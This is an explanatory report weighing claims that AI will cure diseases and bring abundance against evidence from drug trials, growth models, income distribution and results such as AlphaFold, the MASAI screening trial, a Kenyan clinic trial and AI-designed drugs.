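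Vertex's record shows how fast a trial can go and why few go that fast. Its combination drug for cystic fibrosis won approval 1,043 days after human trials of its newest ingredient began, without the FDA's accelerated track. It was the company's fourth drug for the disease, and Brown and colleagues note that each of the earlier ones took more than 2,000 days. Cystic fibrosis comes from faults in a single known gene. The health researcher Catherine Young points out in Huffington's article that cancer, by contrast, is more than 200 distinct diseases.

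Huffington adds an objection of her own, that around 80% of chronic disease and early death comes from how people live, which no AI can cure. But drugs often treat diseases that people's habits helped to cause. Statins lower cholesterol whatever the patient had for dinner, and Ricks's company makes a fortune from drugs that reduce appetite. (Huffington runs a company that sells help with changing habits.)

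Drug companies have interests here too. A cure could wipe out the market for a treatment that patients take for life, and executives who say that drug development is very hard are also defending their prices and their own importance. But they would gain a great deal from getting drugs to market sooner. The FDA gives out vouchers that shorten its review by about four months, and Brown and colleagues report that companies have paid $100 million or more for one. Drug companies are also among Anthropic's customers. If Ricks believed that AI could finish his trials in a year, he would have a strong reason to buy it.

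### Amodei's answer

Amodei anticipated much of this in a 2024 essay. He borrows the idea of a limiting factor from economics. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He asks what would limit biology once intelligence was plentiful, and his answer is close to Ricks's. He says that cells and animals take time to grow and respond, and that clean data are scarce. Living things are also so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part, and human trials involve a lot of bureaucracy.

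He thinks skeptics wrongly picture AI as software for analyzing data that humans have already collected. He has in mind a virtual biologist that would choose the experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new ways of measuring things. He expects the other factors to limit it severely at first, but thinks it would find ways around many of them over time.

Better tools are central to his case. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring cells or altering them precisely, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He guesses that AI could increase the rate at least tenfold. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system,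 since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since most discoveries don't depend on one another, a large population of AI researchers could work on many at once.

At ten times the rate, his century of progress would take ten years. He thinks progress could hardly go much faster, because some discoveries have to wait for others and experiments need repeating.

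Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because the drugs barely work. Statistics support this, since the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Recruitment is one of the main delays, so this could save a lot of time. Amodei also hopes that better cell and animal models, or computer simulations, will mean fewer failed attempts in people, and that AI will help to reform the trial system itself. He estimates about one year per drug from start to finish, with a few attempts where necessary.

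The one-year figure is the hardest part to believe. His example is the COVID vaccines, which he says took nine months, though US regulators granted only an emergency authorization in that time. Those trials were also quick because, in a pandemic, enough volunteers soon caught the virus for researchers to compare the groups. Alzheimer's patients decline over years, and researchers testing prevention have to wait for healthy people to fall ill. None of Brown and colleagues' 405 drugs took less than 984 days.

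A drug's rare dangers are no easier to find when its benefit is large. To be fairly sure that a side effect affects fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers have to observe about 3,000 people taking the drug and see no cases of that side effect.

Reform could help, as the FDA's experience with accelerated approval suggests. This track lets the agency act on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Brown and colleagues found that drugs on this track spent about three years less in development. Some of that difference may arise because the track suits diseases in which early signs appear quickly.

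The history of drug development also gives reason to doubt that better tools lead to cures as readily as Amodei supposes. Since 1950, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, even though biologists discovered the structure of DNA and learned to read and edit genes in that time. Stricter rules and the exhaustion of easy targets may explain much of the decline, and cheap AI labor would lower the cost of research. But treatments also take years to follow a discovery. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen site, and the first treatment based on it won approval in late 2023. At that pace, a tool that AI invented in 2028 would yield its first treatment in 2039.

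Ricks and Amodei both think that human trials set the pace of progress, but they disagree about whether AI will produce drugs good enough to make those trials short. Phase II results should show who is right well before 2036. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that small companies that use AI have so far done no better in phase II than similar companies that don't.

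A century of progress in laboratory biology within ten years seems possible if AI becomes as capable as Amodei expects. The promise to investors also requires the treatments to work almost at the first attempt, get through trials at record speed, and reach nearly everyone.

### Living to 150

Amodei also suggested in 2024 that AI could double the human lifespan to 150. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes a passage in which he called this "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. But that was a gain of 35 years, and another 35 would bring it to 110. He reaches 150 only by assuming that each century of progress multiplies life expectancy rather than adding the same number of years.

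*The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit* (2026), a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, extrapolates the 20th-century rise in global life expectancy, which was about three months per calendar year. If that rate continued, life expectancy would reach 91 by 2100 and pass 150 in the middle of the 24th century, which the blogger considers almost certainly a fantasy.

Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* explains that past gains in life expectancy came mainly from preventing early deaths, especially among infants and from infections. Saving a baby can add 80 years to a life, far more than saving an 80-year-old. In 1990 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because the people spared would soon die of something else. So even if Amodei's forecast about the four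 diseases came entirely true, most people would still die long before 150. He accepts that slowing aging would take different treatments from the ones that stopped children dying.

There is little evidence yet that anyone can slow aging in people. In the two-year CALERIE trial of about 220 healthy adults, the dieting group cut their calories by roughly 12%. Their pace of aging slowed by 2 to 3% on one measure based on chemical marks on DNA, but two other measures based on such marks did not change. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, but nobody has shown that it or any other drug lengthens human life by slowing aging.

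This forecast is also much harder to test than one about a single disease. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug can show within a couple of years whether patients are declining more slowly. To show that a drug slows aging enough to lengthen life, researchers would have to follow healthy people for decades. Even someone who is 100 today could not reach 150 before 2076.

Amodei acknowledges that drugs against aging need a faster cycle of testing. A reliable measure of biological age would provide one. Researchers can use old blood samples to check whether such a measure predicts when people die, but not whether a drug that improves the measure also postpones death. If a company announced in 2036 that its treatment had made 70-year-olds biologically 35, investors would have to wait decades to find out whether those patients lived longer.

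## Whether AI would bring abundance for everyone

Promoters who say that AI will make everyone rich are claiming both that it will greatly raise output (the total value of what an economy produces) and that most people will get a good share of it. Output could grow tenfold and leave most people no better off if the owners of the machines kept the increase.

### Adding up the tasks

The best-known cautious forecast of AI's effect on growth comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first released in 2024, treats the economy as a list of tasks. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem and works best when the changes are small.

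His calculation for the United States covers ten years.

1. AI could affect tasks that account for 19.9% of the economy.
2. Only 23% of that work would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI would cut the labor cost of those tasks by 27%. Labor makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%.

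That is the gain for the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was too high because the experiments behind the 27% had measured fairly easy tasks, so he lowered the ten-year figure to under 0.53%.

The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. Acemoglu got almost the same number, but as the total for ten years.

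Acemoglu's inputs are also out of date. The 27% came from experiments with early AI writing and customer-service tools, before there were agents that could finish a programming job alone. But doing more tasks would not be enough for AI to produce abundance. If AI could do every task in the economy but still saved only 14.4% on each, productivity would rise by 14.4%. That would be welcome, but it is too small a gain to make money stop mattering, which is what Musk predicts.

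### When AI does the research

Acemoglu largely left out scientific discoveries made by AI because he didn't expect them to affect growth much within ten years. Other economists build their models around such discoveries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops. Better AI speeds up research, including AI research, and higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a "singularity", at which growth in the model becomes infinite.

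Nobody expects infinite growth in practice. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports a more modest definition of explosive growth, under which world output rises by more than 30% a year, fast enough to double in under three years.

Whether AI research speeds up or slows down depends on a number called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling would then take between 11% and 28% less time than the last. AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months,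 provided r stayed that high and nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed progress.

This is a forecast about software, though, and people also want houses. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain why extremely good software might not make an economy extremely rich. They treat tasks as links in a chain, so that having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Imagine ten equally important tasks, with total output Y given by 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀. If AI supplies an unlimited amount of one task, total output rises by only 11%. Unlimited amounts of five tasks would double it, and nine would multiply it by ten. Output becomes unlimited only when AI does the tenth task as well. (The example ignores workers who move from the automated tasks to the others, which would help.)

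Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past and ran their model forward. If AI continues the past pattern across the American economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Growth explodes if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, but not until about 2060. Their numbers are preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to work out which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call "heroic".

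These forecasts differ mainly in how much work they assume AI will leave to people, and for how long. Acemoglu assumed that AI would take over a small part of the economy within ten years and do little of the research. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough, whereas Jones and Tonetti expect the last human tasks to remain for decades. Acemoglu's assumption about research now looks mistaken, since AI is already helping to build its successors. It is much less clear how soon AI will be able to do physical work such as repairing a roof.

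Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI's dangers may arrive well before the abundance does. Growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, but breaking a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at programming to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### What economists have measured in 2026

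The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, credits spending on AI infrastructure and strong consumer spending. Most of AI's contribution so far comes from building it, though a promoter might take this growth as the start of the promised boom.

Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that US output would be about 0.3% smaller without the surge in data centers, or 0.6% smaller without both the surge and the stock market boom that came with it. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. Companies are spending roughly $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, but Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra investment goes to imports, which add to other countries'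 output instead.

Spending $840 billion a year on something useless would also raise output for a while. Furman deliberately left out any gains from using AI, and he calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity, and that the recent improvement mostly began too early for AI to explain it.

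One reason is that most firms still use AI only lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues, though adoption is growing rapidly.

Programmers use AI most, so their work gives the best early evidence of what happens when it spreads. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, saved 180% more batches of changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

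The economists think the work piles up where people still have to review code and decide what to release. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck in separate data from 718 firms. After the firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the updates needed revision.

Better tools have so far widened the gap between developers' coding activity and the software they release. With simple autocomplete, releases rose by about a quarter as much as coding activity, but with all the tools together, releases rose by only a sixth as much. Still, a 30% increase in finished software is a lot, and Demirer and colleagues could not count programs that companies write for their own use.

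These figures can't be used to predict what superintelligence would do, because they describe AI that needs a person to check its work, and a superintelligence would presumably check its own. Most of the models, including the more explosive of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, also predict slow growth in 2026, because the big gains come only when the last human tasks are automated. A better early sign of abundance would be the number of finished products growing as fast as the amount of code, with fewer people involved.

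### Who would receive the income

Today, most working-age people share in growth through their wages. An employer pays someone $40 an hour because no person or machine will do the job as well for less. If an AI can do it just as well for $4, the worker has to accept about $4 or find work that AI cannot do.

While some essential tasks still need people, those who can do them may become very well paid, because all other work has to wait for them. Once AI can do everything, they lose that advantage, and the income goes to whoever owns the AI and the land, energy and chips it runs on. The conditions that would produce the most growth would therefore also do the most damage to wages, the usual way of sharing it. This has not happened yet. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on jobs as small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers.

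Optimists argue that falling prices will make up for falling wages. Hanna and Bender quote Andreessen's prediction that AI will "crash wages" and create a "consumer cornucopia" in which goods cost almost nothing to produce. This is possible. Someone whose pay falls by half while prices fall by three quarters can buy twice as much as before. But AI can't make more land in central London, and someone with no income can't pay even a very low price.

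Consumers have benefited from new technology before. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, disputes the idea that only oligarchs gain from AI. Smith cites research that found large benefits to ordinary households from online shopping and good internet access, though people in those households mostly still had jobs.

How much of the gain reaches customers also depends on competition. If several companies sell equally good AI, they have to cut their prices, but a company with no close rival can keep much of the gain as profit. AI Now Institute researchers argue that the need for ever more data and computing power has already entrenched a handful of firms, and that AGI would concentrate power further. Free models that anyone can run would increase competition. Carollo and colleagues report that such models, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly, though fewer than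 6% of American consumers who use AI were using them in March 2026.

The other way to benefit is to own shares, but ownership is very uneven. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned stock.

Governments could spread the gains through taxes and transfers. Paying every American $20,000 a year would cost nearly $7 trillion, about a fifth of current US output. If AI quadrupled output, the same payment would take only about a twentieth. Growth would make the payments much easier to afford, but voters and legislators would still have to approve them. They might have to do so early, while workers can still strike and governments still depend on workers' taxes.

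### Proposals for sharing

Critics complain that promoters skip the question of whether everyone would share in the abundance. Hanna and Bender call AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract, because the promise of it encourages people to wait for abundance instead of paying for public services now. AI Now Institute researchers worry that a government that expects AI to make all the discoveries soon may see no reason to pay human scientists.

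Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive "universal basic compute", a share of access to a powerful AI that they could use, sell or give away. Hanna and Bender mock the idea that this would meet anyone's needs. If intelligence becomes wildly abundant, as Altman also expects, a share would probably sell for very little.

Amodei's proposals have been more conventional. He told the news site Axios in May 2025 that governments could collect a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model and redistribute it. In his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, he recommended progressive taxation. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls his remedies reasonable but too modest for someone who thinks AI may soon be able to destabilize civilization.

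The arithmetic supports that complaint, at least for the token tax. If AI companies took in $1 trillion a year, a 3% tax would raise $30 billion, or about $88 per American. A much higher rate, or a public stake in the companies, could raise far more, but it would also take far more from their owners.

The promise of abundance for everyone also covers billions of people outside the United States. The US government can tax OpenAI and Anthropic on their profits, but most other governments can tax at most what the companies earn from local customers. The $30 billion, divided among everyone in the world, would come to less than $4 each. Someone in Bangladesh who had lost their job to AI would have to hope that AI made food and housing very cheap, or that American voters were willing to send far more money abroad than they ever have.

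## What machine learning has already delivered in science and medicine

AI's promoters can cite results as well as forecasts. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Swedish radiologists find more breast cancers when AI helps them read scans, and in the autumn of 2026 AI proved a conjecture that computer scientists had worked on for two decades. Promoters can fairly point to these results when critics call the promise of cures hype.

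How much machine learning has delivered depends on what counts as a benefit. An AI system may predict something more accurately than people could before, or discover something new, alone or with scientists. It may help a patient live longer or suffer less. It may also benefit a whole population, for example by reducing a country's breast cancer deaths. Success of one kind doesn't guarantee the next. Software that spots more tumors makes better predictions, but it helps nobody if the extra tumors were harmless.

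AlphaFold is a specialized system trained for one job, while Claude and GPT are general-purpose models that can write a poem, debug a program or search a genome. Both the promise of ending disease and the fear of catastrophe are mainly about later, more capable general-purpose models.

### Better predictions of proteins and weather

A protein starts as a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts from the order of the amino acids where the atoms will end up, and gives a confidence score for each part. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had solved. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably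 touch in the folded protein. In a 2020 contest on structures that the organizers had kept secret, about two thirds of its predictions came close to experimental accuracy. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

Some of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are wrong. In 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions directly with X-ray measurements. Many matched remarkably well, but others were distorted even where the confidence score was very high. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. Even with a correct structure, a biologist still doesn't know whether blocking the protein would help a patient, and choosing the wrong target is one of the main reasons drugs fail.

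The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, has tried to measure AlphaFold's effect on later research. It found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, a figure DeepMind often quotes. That suggests the software has helped experimenters more than it has replaced them. But early users may have been unusually productive anyway, and comparing users with non-users cannot fully rule that out. The same analysis found that papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, though such citations don't show that patients have benefited.

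Individual discoveries are easier to trace. Biologists usually search for new enzymes by looking for sequences similar to those of known ones. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and her team combined AlphaFold 2's predicted structures with older software to find previously unknown members of Cas13, a family of CRISPR enzymes.

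Weather forecasting has changed in a similar way. Conventional forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer. GraphCast, which Rémi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, learned instead from about forty years of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago, and repeats this step until it has a ten-day forecast. The whole forecast takes less than a minute on one machine. Lam and colleagues found it more accurate than the leading European physics model on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

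The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physics model, began issuing forecasts from its own AI model in February 2025. These AI models still depend on conventional methods to estimate the current weather, and they learned from historical records that physics models helped to fill in.

### Discoveries in mathematics and biology

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with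 code that lets a computer check the proof.

OpenAI also released a proof that day of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some choice of values satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if even a few rules have to be broken. Given enough possible values for each variable, no fast method could reliably distinguish a list in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which only 1% can (assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution).

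The result settles the limits of many practical calculations, such as dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that no fast method can guarantee more. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such a construction is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only rearranges what people have already written.

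This is a major discovery, but its immediate practical benefit is that people can stop looking for better methods that don't exist.

Claude's best-known find in biology is at a much earlier stage. It is a system called ART, which Anthropic's founders described to investors as a molecular machine that might help with gene editing. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. In DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed a long run of repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes. The layout resembles the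 part of CRISPR that stores the guides for where to cut.

Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those molecules. Nobody knows what ART does or has shown it editing a gene. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that CRISPR also began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. CRISPR took decades to yield a treatment, and most odd repeats presumably never yield one.

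Doudna's group has got further with a specialized system. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that her team used an AI design platform to make a new enzyme that binds and cuts DNA.

Claude's share of the credit for ART is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search drew on far more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.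 If Mestre is right, ART is just as real, but it is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone.

Claude's protein designs relate more directly to medicine. They are binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do. Anthropic reports in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) that two Claude models designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs stuck, compared with the 10 to 15% typical today, and each target used to take a specialist weeks or months. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A general-purpose model can therefore already speed up an early step in drug design, though a binder that works in a test tube must still go through nearly all the usual steps to approval.

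### A Swedish trial of breast screening

A recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in diagnosis comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested its use in both in randomized trials. The largest of the breast screening trials, MASAI, enrolled 105,934 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, a specialized AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that a single radiologist could read many of them. The system's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

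Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That view is reasonable, but some small cancers would never have troubled the patient, and nobody can tell from a scan which ones those are.

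The researchers therefore chose a different main measure, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed, found after a clear scan and either before the next one is due or within two years of a woman's last scan. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 women in the whole trial. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89.

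ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* turned this into a claim that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The trial cannot support so firm a statement. Its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI was not more than 20% worse than two radiologists, and they succeeded, narrowly. They also found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and that difference was statistically significant. The rate of false alarms was the same.

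At these rates, screening would find about 1,400 more cancers per million women. The best estimate for interval cancers is 210 fewer, with a range from about 600 fewer to about 300 more. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them earlier may still help. How many women will live longer as a result is unknown, because the trial compared interval cancers, not deaths.

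MASAI is still the best evidence in this section that AI already does some good for patients. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial, and the women in it were ordinary participants in a national screening program. At worst, the AI did about as well as a second radiologist, with much less work for radiologists.

Results on old scans can look better than results in a working clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service. The system identified 54.1% of cancers, including some that appeared only later, while the first radiologist to read each scan identified 43.7%. When the researchers ran the same system on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to reset its threshold for flagging possible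 cancer because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

### Language models in a Kenyan clinic

Language models have often done well on written cases. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial of 92 doctors in which those with GPT-4 managed five simulated patients better than those with only the usual reference works. The trial involved no real patients, so it could not show a benefit to them.

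*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports one of the first large randomized trials to test whether patients do better when clinicians have a language model to help them. The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most care. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers a language model built into their record system and left 51 without it. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

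Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. Patients in the two groups did about equally well, with treatment failing within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Correct use of antibiotics and treatment of high blood pressure did not measurably improve.

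One reason may be that officers often ignored good advice. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which the model raised a serious alarm and judged its advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but the officers fully followed it in less than a fifth. There was also little room for improvement, because most patients had infections and were likely to recover whatever the officer did.

The result is disappointing for anyone who expected AI to transform primary care, but it doesn't show that the tool is useless. The model cost four cents per patient, so if the trial's best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, each failure prevented cost about $8. Finding out would take a bigger trial, which should use a newer model because those available in early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

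### Drugs that AI helped to design

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one specialized AI system to identify a protein called TNIK as a cause of scarring and another to generate molecules that would block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, much less than usual. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

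*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the drug's first trial in patients. Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the disease gets worse. It rose by 98.4 milliliters in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20.3 milliliters in those on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

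An improvement would be remarkable, because existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. Because the trial tested three doses, the best result probably overstates that dose's effect. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the effect on quality of life was largely inconclusive, and the researchers asked for longer and larger trials. The first patient in a phase III trial took the drug on September 9, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services to drug makers.

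As of November 18, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the agency should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered depends on the definition, because Nimbus found it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs up to October 9 but doesn't record whether anyone used AI to find them. Some researchers surely did, if only for routine tasks, so a promoter using a looser definition could probably claim that an AI drug has already been approved.

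Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an ALS drug from Verge Genomics that got no further than an early trial. An eczema treatment from BenevolentAI failed in phase II in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. Most drugs fail, so a few failures prove little about AI.

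In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I trials, compared with the usual 47%, so AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people can safely take. About 40% passed phase II, but that figure came from a handful of drugs. According to an analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 and cited by IntuitionLabs, 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials. Sixty had finished phase I, and only eight had finished phase II.

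### Where the results thin out

| Case | Kind of AI | Better prediction | New discovery | Better patient outcome | Gain for a population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Specialized | Yes, with some confident errors | Yes, by scientists who use it | Not shown | Not shown |
| Weather models | Specialized | Yes | Not their purpose | Not their purpose | Likely, but hard to measure |
| OpenAI's proofs | Unreleased model, working from written prompts | Not their purpose | Yes | None | None so far |
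| ART | General-purpose | Not its purpose | Yes, though who was first is disputed | None | None |
| Claude's binders | General-purpose | Yes, a higher hit rate | New molecules for known targets | None yet | None |
| MASAI | Specialized | Yes | Not its purpose | More cancers found early; effect on deaths unknown | Less work for radiologists |
| Kenyan clinics | General-purpose | Better notes and plans | Not its purpose | Not shown | Not shown |
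| Rentosertib | Specialized | A promising target and molecule | A new candidate drug | Encouraging in about 18 patients | None yet |

The table has many more successes on the left than on the right, partly because a prediction takes seconds to make, while a fall in a country's death rate takes years to appear. Even an excellent technology would show this pattern early on. The other reason is that something can go wrong at each step, as it did in Kenya, where the advice was good but the officers didn't take it.

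Weather forecasts have come closest to reaching a whole population. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, which helps them decide what to plant and when. In an earlier randomized trial across 250 villages in the state of Telangana, Fiona Burlig and colleagues found that farmers who received a monsoon forecast changed how much they planted and spent. That trial used a forecast from an older method, so it is evidence that good forecasts are useful in general, but it doesn't measure what AI added.

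AI could also improve breast screening by reducing radiologists' workload. Many programs, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read each scan but have too few radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If AI saves 44% of the reading, a country could screen more women with the same staff, even if the AI found no extra cancers.

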